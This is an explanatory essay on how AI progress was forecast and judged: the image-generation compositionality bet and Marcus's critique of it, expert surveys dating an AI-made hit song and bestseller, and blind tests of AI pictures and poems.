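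Chen's evaluation in January 2024 resolved the question as no, and some of the people who had bet on yes were furious with him. They had been forecasting both how good the models would be and how strictly Chen would judge them. DALL-E 3 was one prompt short and had two near misses on the fox, so a more lenient judge might have ruled the other way.

Someone who said 62% gave what happened a 38% chance, nearly four times the 10% given by someone who said 90%, so the first forecast was better on this question. One miss does not show that either crowd was badly calibrated, but both expected faster progress than Chen found, while Vitor expected slower progress than occurred.

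### How hard the bet was to win

Alexander needed only three correct pictures out of fifty, as long as they came from three different prompts. Suppose that a model gets any given picture right with probability p, independently of the others. A prompt fails only if all ten pictures are wrong, so it passes with probability

q = 1 − (1 − p)^10

and the chance that at least three of the five prompts pass is

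10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

If p is 0.1, then q is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65, and the model wins the bet about 77% of the time. The last column of the table gives the model's chances with only one attempt at each prompt.

| Chance that one picture is right | Chance that a prompt passes | Chance of winning the bet | Chance of winning with one attempt per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 5% | under 0.1% |
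| 5% | 40% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 6% |

A model could therefore be a strong favourite to win while getting nine pictures in ten wrong, an error rate too high for anyone to say that a human illustrator had mastered following instructions.

In practice the rule was stricter than this calculation suggests, because some prompts are harder for a model than others. DALL-E 3 got 11 of its 50 pictures right, or 22%. If it had been equally good at all five prompts, it would have won the bet about 99% of the time. But nine of the 11 correct pictures were of the cat and the other two were of the farmer. It never got the llama, the raven or the fox right, so the extra attempts at those prompts didn't help.

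The bet tested a stronger claim than the one Vitor had originally made. He had said that *truly solving* the problem was AI-complete, which allows for a model occasionally getting a picture right by luck. When he accepted the ten-picture rule, he bet that models would almost never get most of these prompts right, so he could have lost the bet and still been correct about his original claim.

GPT-4o did much better than the bet required. A model that got half of its pictures right would produce five correct pictures in five single attempts only about 3% of the time, so if the account of the test is accurate, GPT-4o probably got more than half of prompts like these right. That is a large improvement on the models of 2022, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o would get every prompt right.

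### Marcus's objections

Marcus had no part in the bet but had been criticising it since 2022. He objected to the ten attempts, which no pupil gets on an exam question, and to drawing conclusions from five prompts. Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, compared Imagen's three out of five to a run of heads from a fair coin. The comparison is too harsh, because a coin comes up heads half the time, while a picture would hardly ever contain a llama with a bell on its tail by chance. He objected more convincingly that Alexander had tried several models and reported the best one as a win. The terms allowed this, but it makes a lucky result more likely. If four models each have a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one does is 34%.

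Alexander replied in September 2022 that he had claimed only "some evidence" that ordinary progress would be enough, and he accepted that Marcus had made useful points about how sure anyone should be after five examples.

After GPT-4o passed all five prompts, Marcus agreed in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won. But he objected to the opening of Alexander's post, which described the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality". He considered this a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone proves a modest claim and then takes credit for a much bolder one. He gave two reasons for thinking the bolder claim was false.

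His first reason was that the prompts had been public for three years, so they could have ended up in the training data, and a company could even have produced extra training examples to fix these failures. The second was that GPT-4o still failed on new prompts. He asked it to draw five characters side by side on a stage: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor holding a bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the man had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel.

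Contamination is possible but doesn't fit the evidence very well. Alexander answered that GPT-4o did about as well on new prompts of similar difficulty. One suspicious commenter on Astral Codex Ten proposed a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit wearing eyeshadow, then agreed that the picture was convincing. Marcus himself reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top.

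A prompt can also be famous for years without models learning to draw it. Marcus made "horse rides astronaut" notorious in 2022, because the generators of the time kept putting the astronaut on the horse. In *Image generation*, he reported that Google's Imagen 4 failed four times out of four when he tried the prompt in June 2025. If companies had been training their models to pass well-known tests, this would have been an obvious one to include.

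His stage prompt is better evidence. It shows that GPT-4o had not mastered compositionality in general, which is all Marcus needed. But most of the mistakes he lists in the first picture are different in kind from DALL-E 2's. DALL-E 2 mixed up who was wearing what, whereas GPT-4o apparently kept the five characters separate but had trouble giving them unusual numbers of arms, heads or wheels. Commenters on the blog had noticed similar failures with clocks, which models tend to draw at ten past ten, the time clocks show in advertisements. In these cases a model may process the sentence correctly but still be unable to draw something so unlike its training pictures.

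### Shallow and deep patterns

Alexander took the result as support for his view that there is no fundamental difference between matching patterns and really understanding, though critics often say that AI models do only the first. He thinks models start with shallow patterns and move on to deeper ones, and that we call it real understanding when the patterns are as deep as those people can match.

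The fox prompt shows what he might mean. One shallow pattern is that lipstick goes on people, and a model that relies on it will put the lipstick on the astronaut. A deeper pattern is that in English a phrase such as "wearing lipstick" usually describes whatever comes just before it, even when that is a fox. A model that has learned this will get the picture right, along with many other odd pictures it has never seen.

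Alexander also described a failure that might count against him. He asked GPT-4o for a fox wearing lipstick and reading a newspaper with a headline about the bet, with a red basketball under its arm and, on its shoulder, a raven with a key in its mouth. GPT-4o could not get it quite right. A clever person can follow an instruction of almost any length, so perhaps people have something that the models lack.

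He answered that the model is like a person who hears a long instruction once and has to remember all of it. He compared this with mental arithmetic, where models, much like people, could multiply two-digit numbers but not three-digit ones. He admitted that he could not prove this, and that the comparison with a person is awkward because the model has access to the prompt the whole time. He expected the problem to go away when models could draw part of a picture, check it against the prompt and then continue. He conceded that people have a kind of mental agency that AI still lacks, but he thought this was a large difference of degree.

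A difficulty with Alexander's view is that it can explain any result. If a model succeeds, it has found a deep enough pattern, and if it fails, it needs a deeper one. Marcus can respond to any success by moving on to a harder prompt. To tell the two views apart, one has to look at which prompts keep failing. If the difference is only one of degree, failures should become limited to longer and stranger prompts as the models improve. If the models lack some basic ability, some short, simple prompts should keep failing even as the models get better at everything else.

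Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who often works with Marcus, ran the most useful test of this because he repeated 17 prompts that he had tried eight months earlier. He describes it in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2025). He gave ChatGPT three chances at each prompt and explained what was wrong after every failure. It failed on 11 of the prompts in November 2024 and on four in July 2025, when most of its wrong pictures were closer to what he had asked for. It could now draw a rabbit with four ears and a violin with no bridge.

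Alexander would expect the fall from 11 failures to four, but the prompts that still failed were not long. One asked for an aeroplane with eagle's wings, and ChatGPT kept the ordinary wings as well. Another asked for a bicycle with no wheels. By the third attempt only the chain was wrong, and Davis concluded that the AI apparently had "no idea that a bicycle chain is cyclic". ChatGPT also failed on a new prompt that only asked for a bicycle with both pedals visible and correctly aligned.

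These failures give Marcus some support because they involve how the parts of an object fit together. But they are a poor test of language, since a request for both pedals is unambiguous. They also don't clearly show that the generators lack an ability humans have, because many people who know what a bicycle is cannot draw one that would work.

### Since the bet

Marcus ended his reply by offering Alexander another bet. He had found half a dozen clear failures by GPT-4o in less than an hour, and he predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limitations inherent in large language models.

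In September 2025, the linguistics blog Language Log was still publishing examples of GPT-5 putting absurd labels on the parts of pictures (*More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling*, 2025). By April 2026, however, Marcus's best-known example had become much easier for image generators. Willison (2026) posted a picture that another user had made by asking ChatGPT Images 2.0 for a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. The model put all four in the right order, but it added an unrequested road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS" and gave the astronaut strangely long, gripping toes.

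The horse and the astronaut had been public for four years by then, but the whole stack was new and would have been far beyond DALL-E 2. This is still one picture, presumably shared because it was good. It shows that the model can follow a prompt like this, but it is little evidence of how often the model does.

Measuring how often a model fails requires many prompts. In 2022 Tristan Thrush and colleagues published a test of this kind called Winoground, which Marcus recommended over Alexander's five prompts. It gives a model two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants", and the model has to match them. People got about 90% right, and none of the models of the time did much better than chance. But Winoground doesn't test whether a model can draw the pictures, and its 2022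 results are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

The improvement Alexander was hoping for may also have begun to arrive, with models such as Muse Image that revise their own pictures. Revision should help with long prompts, where the model can detect what it left out, but less with a bicycle chain if the model cannot recognize a correct one.

Marcus's prediction could come true even if image generators become very reliable. Suppose a model gets each detail of a prompt right 98% of the time, independently of the others. It will get every detail right in 90% of prompts with five details, which is good enough for most users. With twenty details, that falls to 67%, so someone looking for a counterexample would need about three attempts to find one. A fairer test would limit the length of the prompts and compare the model's failures with those of a human illustrator given the same instructions.

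## When AI researchers expected a hit song and a bestselling novel

While Alexander and Vitor waited to settle their bet about pictures, AI researchers were predicting when machines would write a hit song and a bestselling novel. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, asking much the same questions each time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Another team, which included some of the people behind the 2016 survey, ran its own in 2019, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes the results.

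The people surveyed had recently published at leading AI conferences. They knew the technology well, but few were experienced forecasters. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when machines would match people at everything. About 15% of the researchers contacted that year took part and were paid $50 each. Grace and colleagues found no strong sign that participants differed from those who did not respond.

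### The questions about songs and novels

Three of the tasks on the AI Impacts list were in the arts. One was to compose "a song that is good enough to reach the US Top 40" and output it as a complete audio file. Another was to produce a song "that is indistinguishable from a new song by a particular artist", for example one that experienced listeners could not tell from a new Taylor Swift song. The third was to write fiction, either a novel or a short story, "good enough to make it to" the bestseller list of the *New York Times*.

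AI Impacts asked respondents when each task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. A forecast could therefore be correct even if no AI had produced a hit or bestseller.

Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would be before the task had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible, which AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing. The other half estimated the probability that the task would be feasible within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, which it calls the fixed-years framing. Someone with a settled opinion would give equivalent answers either way.

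Most researchers evidently had no settled opinion. In 2016, the 20 who were asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance of the Top 40 song gave a median of 10. The 18 who were asked for probabilities gave medians of 28% within 10 years and 50% within 20. The first group therefore expected an even chance by about 2026 and the second by about 2036, and the only known difference between the groups was the form of the question. In every later survey, asking for probabilities at fixed years also produced later dates.

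### How three answers become a date

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes how the group combines the two kinds of answer into an aggregate forecast. Each respondent has supplied three points, and each point pairs a year with a probability. The researchers fit a smooth curve through the points, using a family of curves called gamma distributions. Two numbers fix the curve: a shape k and a scale θ, which stretches it over a longer or shorter time. When k is 2, the probability that the task is feasible within t years is

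P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/θ) × (1 + t/θ)

If θ is 6 years, P reaches 10% after 3.2 years, 50% after 10.1 and 90% after 23.3. This curve would fit a respondent who answered 3, 10 and 23 years.

AI Impacts then averages everyone's probabilities for each year. The aggregate 50% year is the year this average reaches 50%.

Zhang and colleagues preferred another method, drawing a single curve from the median of the respondents' shapes and the median of their scales. They cite evidence that this gives more accurate forecasts, and a few extreme answers affect it less.

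The choice of method can matter a lot. Suppose three respondents have curves with a shape of 2 that reach 50% in 5, 50 and 67 years. The median method gives the middle answer, 50 years. Averaging the probabilities gives 33 years, because the first respondent is almost certain by then and contributes two thirds of the combined 50%.

Neither method can properly represent somebody who thinks a machine may never write a bestseller, because every gamma curve eventually rises to 100%. In 2023, AI Impacts entered answers of "never" as 100 million years.

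### Three dates for one bestseller

Writers who quote the 2016 survey give 2046, 2049 or 2059 as the year researchers expected a machine to be able to write a bestseller, though all three dates come from the same answers.

The simplest date, 2046, adds 30 years to 2016, the median wait among those who answered in years. It leaves out everyone who answered in probabilities, but the other two dates include them. Averaging the probabilities gives 2049.5, and the median method gives 2058.8, which Zhang and colleagues round to 2059.

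On the averaged curve, the chance of a machine-written bestseller reached 25% by 2030, while on the median curve it did not reach 25% until 2043. The earlier date is due in large part to a minority of optimists.

The table compares the surveys' results. Each median answer is given as the year of the survey plus the median wait.

| Survey | Method | Top 40 song | Song like a named artist's | Bestselling novel or story |
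|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | median answer in years | 2026 | 2026 | 2046 |
| 2016 | averaged probabilities | 2027.9 | – | 2049.5 |
| 2016 | median curve | 2038.9 | – | 2058.8 |
| 2019 | median answer in years | 2024.5 | not asked | 2034 |
| 2019 | averaged probabilities | 2028.0 | not asked | 2034.8 |
| 2019 | median curve | 2031.2 | not asked | 2034.1 |
| 2022 | median answer in years | 2029 | 2027 | 2032 |
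| 2023 | averaged probabilities | by 2033 | by 2033 | by 2033 |

Grace and colleagues show the 2023 dates for individual tasks on a chart without exact figures, but they state that all but six of the 39 tasks had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The six exceptions on the chart are tasks in mathematics, machine-learning research, physics and house wiring, so all three arts tasks had at least an even chance of being feasible in that time.

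The 2016 survey's dates also come from very few people. AI Impacts had 352 respondents, but it asked each of them about only a few tasks to keep the survey short. Fifteen people answered the bestseller question in years and 12 in probabilities. The date of 2046 is the median of the 15 answers in years, which ranged from 10 to 90. A different 15 researchers could easily have produced a date a decade earlier or later. By 2023 each task had around 250 estimates, which makes the newer dates a much more reliable record of what researchers thought, though not necessarily better forecasts.

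### What had changed by 2019

By every method, the 2019 respondents expected the bestseller much sooner than the 2016 respondents had, even though their milestone was harder to meet. Zhang and colleagues asked when somebody would have produced a novel that "reaches" the bestseller list and made the achievement public. They chose this stricter wording to make it easier to tell later whether the milestone had been met. It should have pushed the dates later, because a laboratory might have the ability for years before anyone used it to publish a novel, but the median curve moved almost 25 years earlier.

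Zhang's team suggest that progress in language models may be the reason. Google introduced BERT, a language model that did well on many reading tests, in 2018, and OpenAI showed GPT-2 in early 2019. This explanation is plausible for the novel but less obvious for the other large drops, which were in mathematics. On the median curve, the forecast date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates, moved about 29 years earlier, and the date for proving new theorems moved about 12 years earlier.

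The drop for the bestseller is also based on answers from only 27 people in 2016 and 35 in 2019. If the two groups didn't really differ, a gap this large would still occur by chance about 6% or 7% of the time, depending on the test. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5% before they call a difference significant.

It is hard to say whether opinion about the hit song changed. The date from the median curve moved almost eight years earlier, from 2038.9 to 2031.2, but the date from the averaged probabilities stayed at about 2028. Someone could therefore report either growing optimism about machine music or no change, depending on which measure they chose.

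The 2019 team also surveyed people who had taken part in 2016. This is a better way to tell whether individuals change their minds, because a new sample may contain different kinds of people. Only one person answered the bestseller question both times, giving 50 years in 2016 and 70 years in 2019.

### The shift between 2022 and 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, so comparing them gives some idea of how researchers reacted. Grace and colleagues tested whether the answers for each task had changed among people who answered in years. They compared trimmed means, which are averages that leave out the most extreme answers, so that one answer of 1,000 years could not greatly shift the average.

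| Task | Fall in the expected wait | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestselling novel or story | 6.1 years | 2.4 to 9.7 | 0.004 |
| Top 40 song | 2.6 years | −1.2 to 6.5 | 0.17 |
| Song like a named artist's | 2.4 years | −0.5 to 5.2 | 0.10 |
| High-school history essay | 1.2 years | −0.2 to 2.7 | 0.09 |

Of the 32 tasks in the test, the bestseller had the largest fall and the lowest p-value. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups did not really differ. The falls for the two kinds of song are too small and uncertain to be confident that opinion changed.

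These figures probably overstate slightly how much researchers changed their minds. Respondents gave a number of years from the present, and the surveys were about fourteen months apart, so even researchers who still expected the same date would have given an answer more than a year shorter in the second survey. After adjusting for this, the expected date moved about five years earlier for the bestseller and perhaps one and a half years earlier for the hit song.

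The largest of 32 changes is also partly due to luck. If no wait had really changed and the tasks were independent, there would be about an 11% chance that at least one had a p-value of 0.004 or less. But seven of the 32 tasks had p-values below 0.05, and luck alone would produce only one or two. Researchers clearly expected several of the tasks sooner, probably including the novel.

The 2023 survey also drew respondents from six publication venues instead of two, which could have brought in people with different views, but this seems to have made little difference here. Forecasts from respondents at the new and old venues differed by only about 0.4 years for both the novel and the hit song.

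Grace and colleagues found that the dates for 21 of the 32 tasks moved earlier between 2022 and 2023 and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier. But researchers had been more optimistic about most tasks in 2016. Of the 18 tasks compared with that year's survey, 15 had later dates in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the bestseller was one of only three that moved earlier.

AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

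### Artists among the last to be automated

In 2023 AI Impacts also asked some respondents to name an existing occupation they thought would be among the last for machines to take over. Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media was the fifth most common category, with 39 answers. Computing and mathematics came first with 91, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56 and management with 49.

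Ten years after Frey and Osborne ranked artists and writers among the workers least at risk of automation, and a year after image generators became popular, a fair number of AI researchers still named the arts when asked which work would be automated last. This doesn't contradict the forecast of a machine-written bestseller by 2033. A program could write one successful novel without being able to do everything that novelists, film directors and journalists do, and the category also includes athletes and coaches, whose work depends on human bodies.

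The answers may be better evidence of how people respond to such a question than of the future of any job. Respondents chose their own job category most often. People know the difficult parts of their own work but see mainly the finished product of other people's, so they may overestimate how long their own job will last.

Respondents also ranked abilities in an order that looks doubtful now. In 2023 they expected a machine to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before machines could routinely prove new theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. Grace and colleagues note that, within a year of the survey, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI has become much better at mathematics since then. The researchers' intuitions about which kinds of thinking are hard did not reliably predict the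 order in which machines would learn them, and neither did the classifier that put technical writers far from novelists.

### Alexander's grading of the forecasts

In 2023, Scott Alexander, the blogger who won the bet about image generators, checked the forecasts against what had happened. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, he used the median answers in years and decided, with the help of judges, which milestones AI had reached.

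The 2016 panel did remarkably well by Alexander's scoring. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six had come later or were overdue, so the panel had no obvious bias in either direction. It had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which Alexander counted as exactly right.

Nine milestones came sooner than the 2022 panel expected, and none came later. For eight of the nine, the respondents had put the chance of such an early arrival below 10%. The judges ruled that ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, met five new milestones. The panel's median forecasts were that those five would take four, five, five, nine and ten years.

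AI had already done some of the tasks when the panel forecast dates for them. The poker program Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019, and Alexander's judges accepted this as playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The 2022 respondents expected AI to reach that level in 2027. They also expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python in 2025, although the judges thought it had done so in 2021.

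One excuse for the errors is that people assume a survey would not ask about something that has already happened, so they look for a harder meaning in the question. Alexander argued that this cannot explain the answers on the five ChatGPT milestones, which nobody had reached at the time. It may still explain part of the error on poker and Python.

Alexander's own explanation is that people asked when an unfamiliar problem will be solved tend to name a number of years that sounds reasonable. If six years sounds right for a problem that is hard but not hopeless, people will say 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. The first group may then look prescient and the second foolish, although both guessed in the same way.

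He tested this by checking how far the dates had moved between the surveys. The dates should have stayed the same if forecasters had learned nothing new, but every date would have moved by six years if they always predicted the same number of years ahead. The median date moved by three years, halfway between the two.

The tasks in the arts do not all fit this pattern equally well.

| Task | Median wait in 2016 | Median wait in 2022 | Change in the date |
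|---|---|---|---|
| Song like a named artist's | 10 years | 5 years | 1 year later |
| Top 40 song | 10 years | 7 years | 3 years later |
| Bestselling novel or story | 30 years | 10 years | 14 years earlier |

The forecast for a hit song moved exactly as far as the forecast for the typical task, so Alexander's explanation may well cover it, but it does not cover the novel. Before ChatGPT existed, researchers had already moved the novel from the tasks they considered very remote to those they considered merely hard. Alexander treats it as one of three outliers, along with proving new theorems and winning the Putnam mathematics competition. In 2016, respondents had predicted that all three were at least 30 years away, and perhaps that seemed too long once they had seen GPT-3.

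His praise for the 2016 panel rests on the 20 people who answered in years, whose forecast for a history essay was 2023. Another 22 answered the same question in probabilities. Zhang and colleagues report that this group's median was only a 25% chance within ten years and 50% within twenty, which puts the essay at about 2036. Averaging all the probabilities gives 2026, which is a good forecast but not an uncanny one.

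Some of the judges' rulings were also generous. Alexander's table lists 2022 as the year AI could answer easily searchable questions better than an expert with internet access, though chatbots often invented facts then. A stricter judge would have moved some of these successes to later years, making the 2022 panel's forecasts look slightly better. The panel would still have been wrong about poker, which it placed eight years after a machine had won.

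The 2022 panel predicted the order of AI's achievements no better than their dates. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the panel expected AI to manage the tasks and the order in which it did, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The task the panel expected first was beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, which AI had not done when he wrote. The survey was therefore very little help in predicting whether songs or novels would come first.

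### Songs on the charts

The median respondent in 2016 gave 2026 as the date for both kinds of song. By then, services such as Suno and Udio could turn a short prompt into a complete recording with instruments and a singing voice, which met AI Impacts' requirement that the whole song be produced as an audio file. It is harder to establish whether the songs are good enough for the Top 40.

In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an AI-generated country act called Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart. This chart counts paid downloads, which few people still buy, and about 3,000 sales in a week were enough for first place. The US Top 40 usually means the first forty places on Billboard's Hot 100, which combines streaming, radio play and sales across all genres. A hit there needs an audience of millions. Topping the download chart for one genre shows that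 some people will pay for a machine-made song, but it is a much smaller success than most of the respondents must have had in mind.

Radio is a somewhat better test, because someone at a station has to choose the song. That autumn "How Was I Supposed to Know?", credited to the AI singer Xania Monet, entered the lower part of Billboard's Adult R&B Airplay chart. Telisha Jones, the woman behind the act, bases the lyrics on her own poems and uses Suno to generate the music and the voice.

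The closest comparison with the Hot 100 comes from Germany, where "Verknallt in einen Talahon", a comic song in the style of 1970s German pop, reached number 48 on the main singles chart in August 2024. Its producer wrote the words himself and generated the music and vocals with Udio. The song became popular partly through TikTok videos and partly through an argument over whether its lyrics mocked immigrants.

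People wrote the words of both songs, so a sceptic can say that the machine did only half the work. AI Impacts did not specify who should write the words, or how many versions a person may generate before choosing one. A producer who generates two hundred songs and releases the best is doing a good part of what a record company does. Cope's selections raised the same difficulty about human choice for EMI.

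In 2023, an anonymous musician calling himself Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song relevant to the milestone about a particular artist. It seemed to feature Drake and The Weeknd, and many listeners found the voices convincing. Streaming services removed it after the singers' record company complained. But Ghostwriter had written and performed the song himself and used AI to change his voice into theirs, so the AI imitated the two singers but did not compose the song.

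This milestone is the easiest of the three to test, because an experimenter can play listeners a real song and an imitation and count how often they identify the real one, as researchers have done with other kinds of machine-made art. The result would depend on the artist. Taylor Swift has changed her style several times, so a song that did not sound like her last album might pass as one from her next album.

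### Novels with some machine writing

The best-documented machine-written books are those whose authors explained how they made them. The journalist Stephen Marche published a short detective novel, *Death of an Author*, in 2023 under the name Aidan Marchine, and said that programs had written about 95% of the text. He planned the plot, wrote detailed prompts and chose among the results, so a professional writer still made most of the decisions that a reader would notice if they were bad.

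In January 2024, Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's main literary awards, for a novel partly about the use of AI. She said that around 5% of the book came word for word from ChatGPT, and those sentences appear in the story as a chatbot's replies. ChatGPT can't reasonably be given credit for the prize.

Other writers have been less open. In 2025 readers found leftover exchanges with a chatbot in several self-published romance novels. Mistakes like these are good evidence that the writer used a chatbot, though they don't show how much of the book it wrote. Most accusations have weaker support, such as a reader's feeling that the prose is repetitive or that certain phrases appear too often. If a publisher withdraws a novel after such complaints, that doesn't establish who wrote it.

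The milestone is hard to date because a novelist who had a machine write most of a bestseller would have strong reasons to keep quiet. Readers might feel cheated, and the publisher's contract might forbid machine-written text. The public record will therefore tend to miss successes, and it will also contain false accusations against people who wrote every word themselves.

### The meaning of "good enough"

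The phrase "good enough to" makes both the hit song and bestseller forecasts hard to score, because a work's place on a chart depends on more than its quality. A celebrity's dull memoir may outsell a better book by an unknown writer. Respondents have to imagine how the machine's work would do under ordinary conditions, but must decide for themselves whether its author has a famous name, a marketing budget or a film adaptation.

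The milestone could be read as requiring work as good as a typical bestseller, or only as good as the worst book that ever reached the list. AI may have been able to meet the lower standard for some time. The question also allows a short story, although the newspaper's list ranks books and a single story would hardly ever appear on it.

AI Impacts also did not say whether the public knows that a machine made the work. Some people would buy the first acknowledged machine-written novel out of curiosity, which probably also drew some of Breaking Rust's listeners. Others would refuse to read it however good it was. For HLMI, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. The novel task included no such instruction, though being human could be a large advantage in fiction, since many readers care who is telling them the story.

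The 2019 wording, from Zhang and colleagues, removes some of this vagueness because anyone can look up whether a song reached the Top 40. But it measures publicity along with musical ability. A machine could pass because a good joke on TikTok made its song popular, or fail because no record company wanted to promote the song.

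## Blind tests of machine-made pictures, poems and stories

In a blind test, judges do not know which works a machine made. This can remove the influence of fame and marketing, which affect a song's place in the charts. In some blind tests, judges try to pick out the machine's work, and in others they choose the work they like better. The results can differ because a reader may recognise a chatbot's poem and enjoy it anyway, or prefer it while believing that a person wrote it.

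Hofstadter's lecture-hall votes on EMI were rough blind tests, with a handful of pieces and no published vote count. Since 2024, researchers, bloggers and newspapers have run much larger blind tests on pictures, poems, prose and songs.

### Fifty selected pictures

In 2024 Scott Alexander asked 11,000 people to sort fifty pictures into human art and AI art. The human works included Renaissance paintings, a Gauguin, a Basquiat and pieces by digital artists, and most of the AI works came from skilled hobbyists. According to Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, the median score was 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Someone who recognised ten of the pictures and guessed on the other forty would also score 60% on average.

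Alexander excluded AI images with garbled writing, misshapen hands or the glossy look that people associate with DALL-E. He also excluded human pictures with legible text or tangled, wrestling bodies, which generators of the time could rarely draw. He acknowledged that these choices made the test unrepresentative of the pictures people ordinarily see.

The selection also means that the score doesn't show how reliable the generators were. A program that makes a convincing picture every time and one that makes one in twenty will get the same score if somebody submits only the second program's best work. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran a similar test on short fiction written by GPT-5, in which people identified about half the pieces correctly. Furret Blog's *Some musings on AI creative writing* objects that a person has already picked the AI entries in such tests.

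Participants did badly on the pictures partly because they judged by style, though Alexander had warned them not to. Given an even mix of human and AI pictures, they would have called 75% human if the style was nineteenth-century and 31% if it was digital art. The only Impressionist picture by a human, Gauguin's view of a village, was also the only one they judged as a group to be AI work. 60% of them also thought AI had made an 1827 painting by Ingres. It shows a temple with Homer's name on it in Greek letters, which to most people looks like the nonsense writing in AI images.

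Alexander also concluded that people slightly preferred the AI pictures, because AI had made the two favourites and six of the ten most popular. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 26 of the fifty pictures were by AI according to his list of attributions, so ten pictures drawn at random would include six or more AI works about 42% of the time. Among the 1,278 people who said they utterly loathed AI art, the two favourites were also by AI, as were five of the top ten, so they did not avoid AI art when it was unlabelled.

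Professional artists scored 66%, and those who also hated AI art scored 68%, which is equivalent to recognising 18 pictures and guessing the rest. Five people got 49 out of 50. If all 11,000 people had been guessing, the odds against anyone scoring that high would have been about two billion to one. These five may have been very good at spotting AI art, but they may also have known some of the paintings. The *AI Art Turing Test* form asked people not to zoom in or use any tools, but Alexander could not check that they complied.

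One artist who did well on an early version of the test told Alexander what she had noticed. In a picture of a ruined gateway that he particularly liked, the ornaments did not look like anything, even a worn-down version of anything, and the arches trailed off for no reason. She said that human artists leave a detail vague when they don't know what it should be. People with her training judged whether the details made sense, while most participants seem to have gone by the overall impression.

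### When judges do worse than chance

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of ten well-known poets, from Chaucer and Shakespeare to Sylvia Plath and the living poet Dorothea Lasky. They used the first five poems it produced for each poet, without selecting among them, and added five real poems by each poet, most of them not famous. Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* reports that 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by one poet and five imitations, and tried to say which were which. They were right about 46% of the time.

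A score of 46% is only a little below the 50% that guessing would give, but over more than 16,000 judgements a gap that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. The readers must have noticed some difference between the two kinds of poem and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The same thing probably happened at Eastman, where nearly everyone took EMI's mazurka for Chopin's.

The difference was obvious. The computer scientist Ernest Davis points out in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024) that nearly all the imitations have a regular beat and four-line stanzas with simple rhymes, even when the poet is Whitman, who hardly ever wrote that way. Davis found that a short rule sorts about 88% of the poems correctly. It attributes a poem to ChatGPT if the poem is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. He devised the rule after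 seeing the poems, which inflates that figure, but the rule also correctly classified 85% of the 702 poems in a 1987 anthology as not ChatGPT's.

So anyone who knew what to look for could have done far better than 46%. Davis thinks showing people five examples of each kind beforehand would have been enough. Nine in ten participants read poetry a few times a year or less, and two thirds did not know their assigned poet at all, but those who reported more experience with poetry did no better.

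In a second experiment, 696 other people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. A third believed that a machine had written all the poems they read, a third believed that people had, and a third had no information about who wrote them. Those who believed they were reading a machine's work gave lower ratings, regardless of who had written it. Those who had no information rated ChatGPT's poems higher than poems written by people.

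Porter and Machery suggest that the machine's poems were easier to understand. Someone reading quickly can grasp the mood of a poem that states its sadness in the first line, but appreciating a difficult poem takes study that the participants had no reason to give it. When explaining their guesses, participants said that the human poems "didn't make sense" more often than they said this about the machine's. The poem they most often mistook for a machine's was a satire by T. S. Eliot on the readers of a Boston newspaper.

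Davis agrees with this explanation, though he considers the imitations dreadful. He also suspects the choice of poets mattered, because few of the ten were trying to please a mass audience. Poems by Kipling, Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker might have done as well as the imitations. A reader who spends a minute on each poem and prefers the easier one does enjoy it more, but that preference is poor evidence of which poem they would value more over time.

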